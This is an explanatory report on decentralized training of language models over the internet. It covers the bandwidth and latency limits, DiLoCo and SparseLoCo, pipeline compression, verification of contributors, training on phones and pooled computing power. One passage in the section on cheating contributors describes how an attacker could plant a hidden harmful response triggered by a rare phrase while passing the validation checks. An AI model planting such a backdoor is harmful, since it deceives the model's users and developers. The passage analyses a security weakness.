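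These measures make cheating harder, but they depend on trusting Pluralis. A credential proves who sent a result but doesn't prove that the result is correct. A network could give the same work to two strangers and compare their answers, but it would get half as much done.

Epoch AI expects engineers to overcome both unreliable machines and mistrust, and considers bandwidth the more serious obstacle. Agora's run supports this view for powerful, well-connected computers, since it finished despite the departures. It provides little evidence about phones, which Agora did not admit.

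### Data movement inside data centres

The largest AI companies face a version of the same problem. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that a three-month training run could not use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 40 times what Grok 4's training used. To finish a larger run in the same time, a company has to divide each update among more chips. Each chip then has less arithmetic to do, and eventually it spends more time moving data than calculating.

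A company could go further by accepting that its chips would often be idle, but at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP it would reach what Epoch AI calls the latency wall. To calculate it, Epoch AI assumed 20 training tokens for each of a model's N parameters. With B tokens per update, training takes 20N ÷ B updates, which have to happen one after another. If chips divide up the work within each layer, they have to exchange results about four times per layer in every update. All these delays have to fit into the time available, so:

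N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × d)

Here T is the length of the training run, L is the number of layers and d is the delay per exchange. For a three-month run with 4 million tokens per update, 120 layers and a 9-microsecond delay, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters.

A 50-millisecond delay, as on the internet, lowers the limit to about 70 billion parameters and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. This limit applies only if the devices share the work within each layer, so internet projects give each device whole layers instead.

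Epoch AI also described a way to raise its first limit. A study that appeared just before its own suggested that developers could use larger batches as they trained on more data. Training would then need fewer updates, and efficiency would not fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit for data centres is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

Delay also limits how fast a data centre can run a trained model. Dividing a model among more chips reduces the time each chip spends reading parameters, but requires more messages between chips. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) balances these effects to find the best number of chips for several well-known models. It assumes that a message takes one microsecond, whereas the delay between the phones is 50,000 times as long.

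### Whether the brain's slow signals matter

The brain works even though its signals take milliseconds to arrive. Messages take about a thousandth as long in a data centre and perhaps ten times as long over a home internet connection. The brain's delays are therefore closer to the internet's than to a data centre's, so delay alone can't explain why phones would struggle to work like a brain.

The brain copes partly because it needs few steps in sequence, perhaps a hundred to recognise a face. If each step took 50 milliseconds, a hundred steps would take five seconds, which is slow but still useful for many purposes.

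The number of connections is a bigger difference. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, whereas a phone usually has one internet connection. As a rough calculation, suppose a million phones each imitate 86,000 neurons. Each phone has to store about 100 million synapses, which fit into 100 megabytes at one byte each. If its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second and identifying each one that fires takes 17 bits, sending a single list of all its spikes takes only 0.15 to 1.5 megabits per second, well within the 60 that a home connection provides.

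But each neuron has about a thousand synapses on other cells. If those cells were on a thousand different phones, each phone would have to send every spike from its neurons a thousand times. That would take 150 to 1,500 megabits per second, not counting the address each message needs. If nine tenths of the connections stayed within the same phone, the traffic would fall to 15 to 150 megabits per second, which a home connection could carry if the neurons fired at the lower rates.

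## How is a model trained over ordinary internet connections?

Training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 over home internet would take 5,000 years if the participants synchronised after every update. Developers who train over the internet therefore synchronise less often and send less data each time, and some also split the model so no participant has to hold all of it. They have used these methods to train models of up to 72 billion parameters from scratch, though mostly on data-centre chips and expensive graphics cards.

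### Many steps alone, then one average

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, gives each node a full copy of the model, as ordinary data parallelism does, but lets the copies drift apart for a while. Each round has four stages:

1. All nodes start with the same parameters.
2. Each node trains alone on its own share of the data for dozens or hundreds of updates, called inner steps.
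3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is known as a pseudo-gradient, because it takes the place of the gradient from a single update.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared parameters. This is the outer step, and the next round starts from the result.

The outcome differs slightly from that of constant synchronisation because, after the first inner step, the nodes calculate their gradients from slightly different parameters, so some of their updates conflict. According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues could take up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss of performance, which cut the data traffic 500-fold.

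At that rate, communication for DeepSeek-V3 over home internet would take about ten years instead of 5,000. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends each change in 4 bits instead of 32, which would reduce that to about 15 months. It also synchronises one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the nodes spend less time waiting. Every participant would still need enough memory for the whole model.

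The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in 2024. Up to 14 nodes took part at once, each with eight H100 chips. Each node trained on its own for 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then the nodes spent about 8 minutes synchronising, so the chips were training about 82 per cent of the time.

### The price of adding nodes

DiLoCo gets less out of each node as the number of nodes grows. Using results that Charles and colleagues published in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is as harmful as cutting the training computation 1.5-fold. It then extends the estimate to 10,000 nodes by assuming that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5:

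1.5 ^ (log₈ 10,000) = 1.5 ^ 4.4 ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 nodes would then need six times as many FLOP as a data centre to train an equally good model. That would be inefficient but not hopeless, since the network would still accomplish as much as about 1,700 nodes training at a data centre's efficiency.

Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it extrapolates very far, assuming that the loss over one eightfold increase will be the same for each of more than three further ones. The largest DiLoCo-style runs provide little evidence for this, because they have averaged the work of at most 20 nodes at a time. With thousands of nodes, the loss could level off, or the average could become nearly useless. Cruz says in *Orion-100B* that returns already diminish beyond a couple of dozen nodes, though his company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival method.

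### Sending only the largest changes

Nodes can also save data by sending only some of their changes. The organisation Covenant AI did this with a method called SparseLoCo when it trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give three equations for what each node does after its inner steps:

Δ = θ − θ_own

S = Q(top-k(β × e + Δ))

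e_new = β × e + Δ − S

θ is the shared parameters at the start of the round and θ_own is the node's parameters after training alone, so Δ is the node's change. The remainder, e, is what the node has not yet sent from earlier rounds, and β shrinks it slightly each round. Top-k keeps the k values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds the kept values to a few bits, and the node sends the result, S. The third equation carries the values top-k left out and the rounding errors over to the next round.

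All nodes then average the changes they receive and update the shared parameters:

θ_new = θ − α × average of S

The factor α sets the size of the outer step. Covenant AI set α to 1 for most of the run, but when progress stalled late in training, the company found that lowering it to 0.65 helped.

Suppose a model has only four parameters and a node may send one change per round. The change is sent in two bits, which allow four values, say −0.10, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. As in Covenant-72B, β is 0.95.

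| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: change (Δ) | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Sent (S) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder (e) | 0 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Round 2: change (Δ) | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Change plus 95% of remainder | 0.05 | 0.097 | −0.029 | 0 |
| Sent (S) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder (e) | 0.05 | −0.003 | −0.029 | 0 |

Parameter 2 never has the largest new change, but by the second round its remainder has built up enough for the node to send it. Without the remainder, the node would have sent parameter 1 both times, and the other nodes would never have received an update for parameter 2. If a second node sends 0.05 for parameter 1 in round 1, the average is 0.075, and both nodes subtract that from their shared value.

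To train Covenant-72B, each node divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending every change in the block at 32 bits would have taken 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The nodes also synchronised only once every 30 inner steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full gradients after every step.

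Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues report these times for connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but 70 seconds seems too short for the amount of data. By the arithmetic above, each node's changes come to about 2 gigabytes. With 20 nodes, each must download the changes of 19 others, or 37 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied separately to each of a node's eight chips, but then the node would need eight times the bandwidth.

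### Splitting the model between smaller machines

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each participant still needs enough memory for the whole model. Training also takes more memory than running a model, because the usual optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates) stores two running averages for every parameter. At 32 bits per number, the parameters and averages of a 72-billion-parameter model fill 864 gigabytes, the memory of 27 RTX 5090s. Covenant AI required every participant to have at least eight B200 data-centre chips. Anyone was free to join, but as Cruz points out, almost nobody could afford to, because such a machine costs about $50 an hour to rent.

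Pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only some of the model's layers, makes much smaller machines useful. In Agora, the system that Pluralis Research used to train its 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, the layers form seven stages, and several machines hold copies of each stage. Separate computers called trainers, which need no graphics card, pass the data along:

1. A trainer sends a passage of text to a machine in the first stage, which returns its activations, the intermediate results that the next stage needs.
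2. The trainer sends the activations to a machine in the second stage, and so on. The last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text and calculates the error.
3. The trainer goes back through the same machines in reverse order and tells each one how its activations affected the error. From this, each machine calculates the gradients for its own layers.

If a machine is slow, the trainers send it less work, and if it disappears, they use another copy of the same stage.

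The main obstacle is sending activations between machines. The activations for a passage of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token and 32 bits per number, come to 671 megabits. Sending them to the next stage at 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, and the machines would have to send the same amount again during the backward pass.

Pluralis made the messages about 100 times smaller by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, and in this model the list has 5,120 numbers. Pluralis let the layers change that list only in about 51 fixed combinations. A machine can therefore send 51 numbers per token, and the next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 from them and a fixed part it already has. The transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

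Pluralis calls the compression lossless because the reconstruction is exact. But the restriction limits what the layers can do, so a model built this way could learn less than an ordinary one. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports similar performance in tests with 8-billion-parameter models. Pluralis ran those tests itself, but another group has used the method successfully with a 1-billion-parameter model.

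Larger models suit this method better. Doubling the length of the list doubles the size of the messages but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so a machine spends a smaller share of its time communicating. The advantage shrinks if a larger model needs more stages, because each stage adds another trip over the internet.

Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their parameters similar. In Agora, they average 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 updates, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 updates. The averaging runs in the background, and a machine may complete up to five more updates before the result arrives. Parameters change slowly enough for a slightly outdated average to be useful. To keep its recent progress, the machine adds the difference between the average and its own earlier values to its current parameters.

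### Reinforcement learning with scattered nodes

After a language model has learned from text, developers often improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet, because the machines that generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients. Each one downloads the model, works alone and sends back text. An attempt of 20,000 tokens is less than 100 kilobytes. The downloads are much larger. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Developers therefore let the machines keep generating with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind.

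Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way for INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every attempt at a problem received the same score, the system discarded them all, because the training relied on differences between scores. Generating attempts took four times as much computation as training, so scattered machines could do most of the computation.

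INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it does not show that such a network could train one from scratch. This kind of reinforcement learning also needs problems whose answers a program can score. Prime Intellect returned to centralized training for its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3.

### The largest runs

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware for each |
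|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 at once | 8 H100s |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | – | – | over 800 | – |
| Node-0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | – | – | over 1,700 graphics cards | a consumer card |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 at once, 330 in all | a card with 24 GB or more |
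| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 | 1 A100 |

The FLOP figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training Covenant-72B took about 50 per cent more computation than GPT-3 did in 2020, but only about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took.

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but received the least training. Macrocosmos split it into 16 stages and ran three copies of each stage, with each copy on its own A100 chip, in five American data centres. The company stopped training after about two days to save money. A model this size should learn from 2 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That would take seven years at Orion's speed of about 9,000 tokens per second.

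Macrocosmos presents Orion as a test of its system, and the test was fairly successful. The activations shrank 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed Cruz gives for the same chips in one place. However, the machines spent 22 minutes synchronising after every 100 minutes of training. The 65 per cent figure seems to leave out these pauses, and including them would lower it to about 53 per cent. Cruz expects to reduce the pauses by synchronising less often.

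0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that in July 2025 it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It also announced that it had begun retraining the model in public, and promised to release the parameters and test results. As Orion shows, a parameter count alone doesn't indicate how much training a model received.

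In June 2026, machines belonging to 128 strangers joined a single training run on Macrocosmos's system within minutes, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*. TAO Daily enthusiastically covers Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosts the system. The account, if accurate, shows that strangers can join a run quickly, but it doesn't show how good a model they can train.

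### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues gave several models the same tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions with four options on academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. All scores are percentages, and most of the FLOP figures again come from the rule of six.

| Model | Trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
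|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | in a data centre | 8 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | over the internet | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | in a data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in a data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

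Decentralized training has had mixed results. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, scored no better than chance on MMLU, although its training used about five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's. Covenant-72B roughly matched two models of similar size that were trained in data centres, and it used less computation than either.

This comparison doesn't rule out that training over the internet made Covenant-72B worse, because the two models learned from different data. Covenant AI finished with higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. After both models had further training as chatbots, K2 scored 79.0 per cent on school-level mathematics problems against Covenant-72B's 63.9, but Covenant-72B did better on harder competition-style problems, with 26.3 per cent against 19.1. A fair test would train the same model on the same data in both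 ways.

LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it was not a major achievement by 2026. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. INTELLECT-1 compares better with models of its own date. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about the same on its capabilities index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained at around the same time with a similar amount of computation. But INTELLECT-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, so it takes far more memory and computation to run.

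Pluralis trained a reference version of Pluralis-8B on the same data, using reliable, identical machines. The reference had only a slightly lower error, but its run lasted for just 27,000 of the 60,000 updates. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from slow and unreliable machines, not from compression. Pluralis-8B learned from 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Meta used for Llama 3 8B, so it should not be expected to be as capable.

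The run processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its hardware could have performed, which is 63 per cent of what a data-centre cluster of H100s achieves when training Llama 3.1 8B. When many contributors left at once, around update 40,000, the error rose, then fell back within a few thousand updates without any intervention.

### Catching contributors who cheat

Contributors who are paid may have a reason to cheat. Snewin gives the example of a machine that sends back random gradients, which take much less computation to produce than real ones. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, attacks and overloading brought the system down almost immediately.

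Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and Bittensor paid contributors for useful work. A system called Gauntlet selected which contributors' changes to use. In each round, a validator tested some of the contributions by applying each one to the model and checking whether the error on a small sample of text went down. The validator also kept a long-term ranking of contributors, because a single small test is unreliable.

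Someone could pass that test by copying another contributor's changes. Gauntlet therefore assigned each contributor different text and compared how much their changes improved the model on that text and on other text. Changes from training on the assigned text should help most there, so a contributor whose changes helped more on other text got a negative score. The nodes also normalized every contribution by its size before averaging, so that nobody could dominate the result by sending very large changes.

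On average, 24.4 nodes submitted changes in each round, and Gauntlet used the changes from 16.9 of them. The others failed a check or served as spares in case a node left. The final model's test scores suggest that cheating did no great damage. But the checks are designed to find changes that reduce the average error, and a skilled attacker could send changes that do this while also teaching the model a harmful response to one rare phrase. Testing the model on a small sample of ordinary text would probably not reveal that response.

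Work in a pipeline is harder to check, because a machine in the middle only turns one set of numbers into another. Snewin calls Pluralis's check for unmodified software a weak form of verification. He suggests that future systems should also verify each stage's results and use averaging methods that still work when some participants are dishonest.

Splitting a model can also protect it from theft, since no contributor to Agora has all the parameters. Avraham and colleagues make the stronger claim that no single party ever possesses the full model, but Pluralis itself did in this run, because it had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of their parameters.

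### How small the devices were

Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 ran on servers with eight data-centre chips each, so they connected a few powerful machines rather than many small devices. Orion's participants each had only one chip, but it was an A100 in a data centre. Macrocosmos also has an open project, Train at Home, that uses the same technology with consumer machines, but Cruz says it needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed.

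Pluralis has come closest to using ordinary people's hardware. Its earlier run, Node-0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, some with connections of only about 80 megabits per second. The machines in a stage had to average their gradients, but because of connection problems, some averaged with only a tenth of the others. Averaging failed too often to repeat each attempt, so the run continued with the partial averages.

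Pluralis was stricter about who could join Pluralis-8B. It estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second. In its tests, averaging failed more often at 50 or 100 megabits per second than at 200. A typical home upload speed would be too slow. Of the contributors' cards, 55 per cent were RTX 4090s and 5090s, 23 per cent were workstation cards and 22 per cent were L40S data-centre cards. Pluralis excluded more powerful data-centre chips to make the test harder.

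Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its 24 machines in the first and last stages provided 30 per cent of the total, and it had another 20 in the middle stages. If those were equally fast, the company supplied more than half. Volunteers tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but 404 of these never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis limited the number of machines partly because the copies of a stage diverge when there are too many.

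None of the runs in the table relied on phones. Phones are used in federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model. Google has used this method to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard, but with models more than a thousand times smaller than Pluralis-8B.

Even research that aims to bring training to smaller devices has mostly used larger ones. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, tested their system on computers at several universities, using GPT-2 Medium and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Training was stable, but both models are far smaller than the ones in the table. The researchers found that even university computers are hard to link, because firewalls block incoming connections and software versions conflict. The universities' chips also support different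 number formats, which can cause undetected errors when the system combines gradients. The researchers got around the firewalls by having every site connect outwards to a cloud server.

The best phones have enough memory to join a pipeline. One layer of a model shaped like Pluralis-8B has about 310 million parameters before compression. With the optimizer's two averages, these take up 3.7 gigabytes at 32 bits, and a top phone has 24 gigabytes of memory. But if each phone held one layer, the model would need 32 stages instead of seven, and every passage of text would cross the internet dozens of times in each direction. The phones would also have to sustain fast connections and heavy computation for weeks, but they overheat and drain their batteries within hours.

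## How much computing power could a network of small devices gather?

Node-0, the run with the most consumer hardware, used about 1,700 graphics cards. People have bought billions of phones, and nobody has yet trained a large model on them. Most of their combined computing power would be hard to use, though, and data centres are adding computing power much faster than phones are.

### All the phones sold in five years

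Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, argue that phones and similar devices could break the big technology companies' hold on AI training. They multiplied the number of phones that each manufacturer shipped from 2020 to 2024 by the speed of the chips in them. The total for about 6.2 billion phones was 9,278 exaFLOPS, or 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. They also calculated how many phones would match the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as 2,048 H100s:

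2,048 chips × 59.3 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 2 trillion FLOP/s per phone ≈ 60,723 phones

A large town has that many phones. But 59.3 trillion FLOP/s is the H100's speed at 32 bits, and developers usually do most training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits reach about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the cluster equals about a million phones.

| Comparison | H100, trillion operations per second | Phone, trillion operations per second | Phones needed |
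|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits on both | 59.3 | 2 | 61,000 |
| 16 bits on the H100, 32 on the phone | 990 | 2 | 1 million |
| 16 bits on both, if that doubles the phone's speed | 990 | 4 | 500,000 |
| 8 bits on the H100, AI processor on the phone | 2,000 | 100 | 41,000 |

The AI processors in the best phones would, in theory, bring the number back down to 41,000. But manufacturers design these processors to run models, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that today's phone chips are poorly suited to training. They hope future phones will be better at it.

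The paper seems to understate the average speed of a 2024 phone. It gives an average of 1.38 trillion FLOP/s and a total of 2,758 exaFLOPS for all the phones of that year, which implies 2 billion phones. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Shipments Grew 6.4% in 2024, Despite Macro Challenges* (2025) counts only 1.24 billion. The paper's own appendix uses 1.22 billion, which raises the average to 2.26 trillion FLOP/s and leaves the total unchanged.

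Even so, the total is probably too high, although Shen and colleagues call it a lower bound. For 2024, the appendix lists every Samsung phone at about 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, faster than any iPhone. For 2022, its range for Samsung started at 0.49 trillion. Samsung sells many cheap phones, so the 2024 figure seems to reflect only its best chips.

If the total is right anyway, all the phones sold in those five years have the same peak speed as about 9.4 million H100s.

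### What a phone could do overnight

The best time to borrow people's phones is at night, when they are charging and not in use. Suppose each phone is free for eight hours a night, and heat from the chip and the charging battery limits it to half its peak speed. Both figures are guesses, though not pessimistic ones. Averaged over a day, each phone supplies a sixth of its peak, and all the phones together supply as much computing power as 1.6 million H100s. This total assumes that every owner agrees and that nobody has broken or thrown away a phone since 2020.

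Most owners would not agree. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins for medical research. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors, according to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. If 5 million phone owners joined a training project, and their phones had the average speed in Shen and colleagues' five-year count, the network would have:

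5 million phones × 1.5 trillion FLOP/s × 1/6 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

That equals about 1,260 H100s, or three fifths of DeepSeek-V3's cluster, before any loss from slow connections. The phones would also drop out every morning, so the network would have to keep moving its work to places where it was night.

Mixing phones with faster machines would be difficult too. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, Avraham and colleagues found that training could tolerate differences of up to 10 to 1 between machines, but an RTX 5090 may be 200 times as fast as a phone.

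Payment might attract more people, but a phone's work is worth very little. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs the largest cloud companies $2.26 per hour, and at 16 bits this chip is about as fast as 1,250 phones. At the same price for the same amount of arithmetic, a network could pay each phone's owner about 1.4 cents a night, or $5 a year. Electricity would take $1.50 of that if the phone used 5 watts. At the same price, the owner of an RTX 5090 could earn up to 38 cents an hour and would spend about 6 cents on electricity, which helps explain why the existing networks recruit people with graphics cards. Shen and colleagues suggest rewarding phone owners with digital tokens or a good reputation, but the tokens' value would depend on what someone would pay for them.

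It is less clear that electricity use is an objection. Shen and colleagues argue that phones would save energy because they need no industrial cooling, which they say takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy. They also compare a small NVIDIA device that uses 7.5 watts during training with data-centre chips that use 250 watts, but they don't account for how much computation each does.

For a fairer comparison, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes data centres that would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s on 10 gigawatts. This appears to be an 8-bit figure, so at 16 bits they would perform about 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, including the power used for cooling. A phone that performs 2 trillion FLOP/s on 5 watts gets 4 × 10¹¹ per watt, or 40% as much. The phone's AI processor would be about ten times as efficient as the data centres if it could reach its advertised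 speed on 5 watts and if engineers could train models on it. The sixfold loss that Epoch AI's rough extrapolation gives for 10,000 nodes would cancel much of that advantage.

Nobody has shown how phones would combine their work. Shen and colleagues give the example of a phone that can handle a model with 100 million parameters when the goal is to train one with 100 billion. They describe training large models on small devices as an open problem and ask other researchers to work on it. They also want to use phones because phones contain text, pictures and other data that AI companies cannot get from the public internet. That data might justify training on phones even if computing power were cheaper elsewhere.

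### What people have already pooled

The number of devices is a poor guide to how many their owners would contribute, so in December 2025 Epoch AI looked at how much computing power people had actually pooled and how much AI hardware existed. The last column below compares each total with the computation used to train Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Size | FLOP in a long training run | Compared with Grok 4 |
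|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/25 |
| Bitcoin's equipment, if the money had bought AI hardware | about $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times |
| All AI chips | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | 8 × 10²⁸ | 160 times |

The figure for all AI chips assumes 100 days at 30 per cent of the H100's 8-bit peak. H100-equivalents measure the capacity of different chips as a number of H100s.

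Folding@home peaked in 2020, when people joined to help coronavirus research. For a time it was faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. Running at that speed for 100 days would have produced 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI compares to the computation used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. Volunteers have therefore already gathered about enough raw computing power to train a frontier model of 2023.

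But Folding@home's computers could work separately, and Kryś and colleagues warn that the work is too different from AI training for the project's FLOP/s to apply directly. The 100-day total also assumes that the network always runs at its peak, whereas Epoch AI assumes that data centres achieve only 30 per cent of theirs. At 30 per cent, the total falls to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the work of so many nodes is also only one-sixth as effective, the total is equivalent to about 10²⁴ FLOP, only twice what Covenant-72B used.

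Hardware has improved a great deal since 2020, so volunteers could now provide more computing power than Folding@home's total suggests. Its graphics processors averaged about 8 trillion FLOP/s each, while an RTX 5090 has a peak of 838 trillion at 8 bits. If 280,000 people each lent an RTX 5090 full-time, the cards could match Grok 4's total in 82 days at 30 per cent of their peak, or in 16 months with the sixfold loss. Few volunteers own such a card, and fewer would leave it running day and night at 575 watts, but this is the most promising case for small devices.

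Folding@home also shows that a network's computing power can depend more on the type of processor than on the number of devices. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the network's 280,000 graphics processors supplied about 94 per cent of its FLOP/s. The 4.8 million ordinary processors supplied the other 6 per cent, so one graphics processor contributed as much, on average, as about 270 ordinary ones.

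Bitcoin is a better guide to what people will do for money. Its miners run machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles by guessing, and the network rewards the winners with new coins. One mining company estimates that it costs $30 million to add a quintillion guesses per second. The whole network makes 943 quintillion per second, so Epoch AI valued its equipment at about $28 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Epoch AI puts the cost of the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion.

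The mining machines would be useless for AI, because their chips can do only one kind of calculation. They are also part of an industrial operation rather than typical small devices, since the $30 million includes $750,000 per megawatt for building a site. But Bitcoin does show that strangers will invest tens of billions of dollars in a shared network if the network pays them. A training network would have to find that money by selling the use of its models or persuading investors that its tokens will become valuable. By mid-2025, the main companies in this field had raised about $145 million, according to Kryś and colleagues, or one two-hundredth of the value of Bitcoin's equipment.

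The stock of AI chips is much larger than either network. At the end of 2025 the largest data centre held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of the world's 15.7 million. Epoch AI reasons that a significant fraction of the rest could be idle for long periods, and that a decentralized run could in theory use it.

However, this stock contains hardly any small devices. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's chips covers data-centre products and leaves out gaming cards. Most of the chips also belong to companies that have their own plans for them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An owner with idle chips can rent them to an AI company, so it would have little reason to give them to strangers. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic, which use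 less than half of this capacity today, could use much more of it within a few years.

There is no comparable total for consumer graphics cards. Kryś and colleagues call for a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from them, which would help predict how large decentralized runs can get.

### Phones are falling behind data centres

The combined speed of the phones sold each year grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Shen and colleagues' figures. The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, down from the roughly sixfold growth Epoch AI found for 2023.

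Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. All the phones sold in 2024 had a combined peak speed equal to about 2.8 million H100s, even with the generous figures for Samsung. In one quarter, a single supplier therefore shipped more than two thirds as much computing power as a year's worth of phones, all of it ready to install in data centres with fast connections.

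### Whether decentralized training can catch up

Decentralized training has nevertheless grown faster than frontier training. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized projects had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest training runs in data centres grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. At the end of 2025 the largest decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier, so:

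years to catch up = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training would take five and a half years to catch up, until the middle of 2031, even if the 20-fold growth never slowed.

The growth will probably slow, because early projects were tiny, and a small project can find twenty times as many participants much more easily than a large one can. Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate that the largest training networks could expand 30 to 3,000 times. With longer runs, they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computation, which Epoch AI says would allow the fast growth to last three to six years. That seems too long, because a network growing 20-fold a year would use up a 50-fold increase in 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase in less than three years. The trend could last longer only if the pool of willing participants also kept growing.

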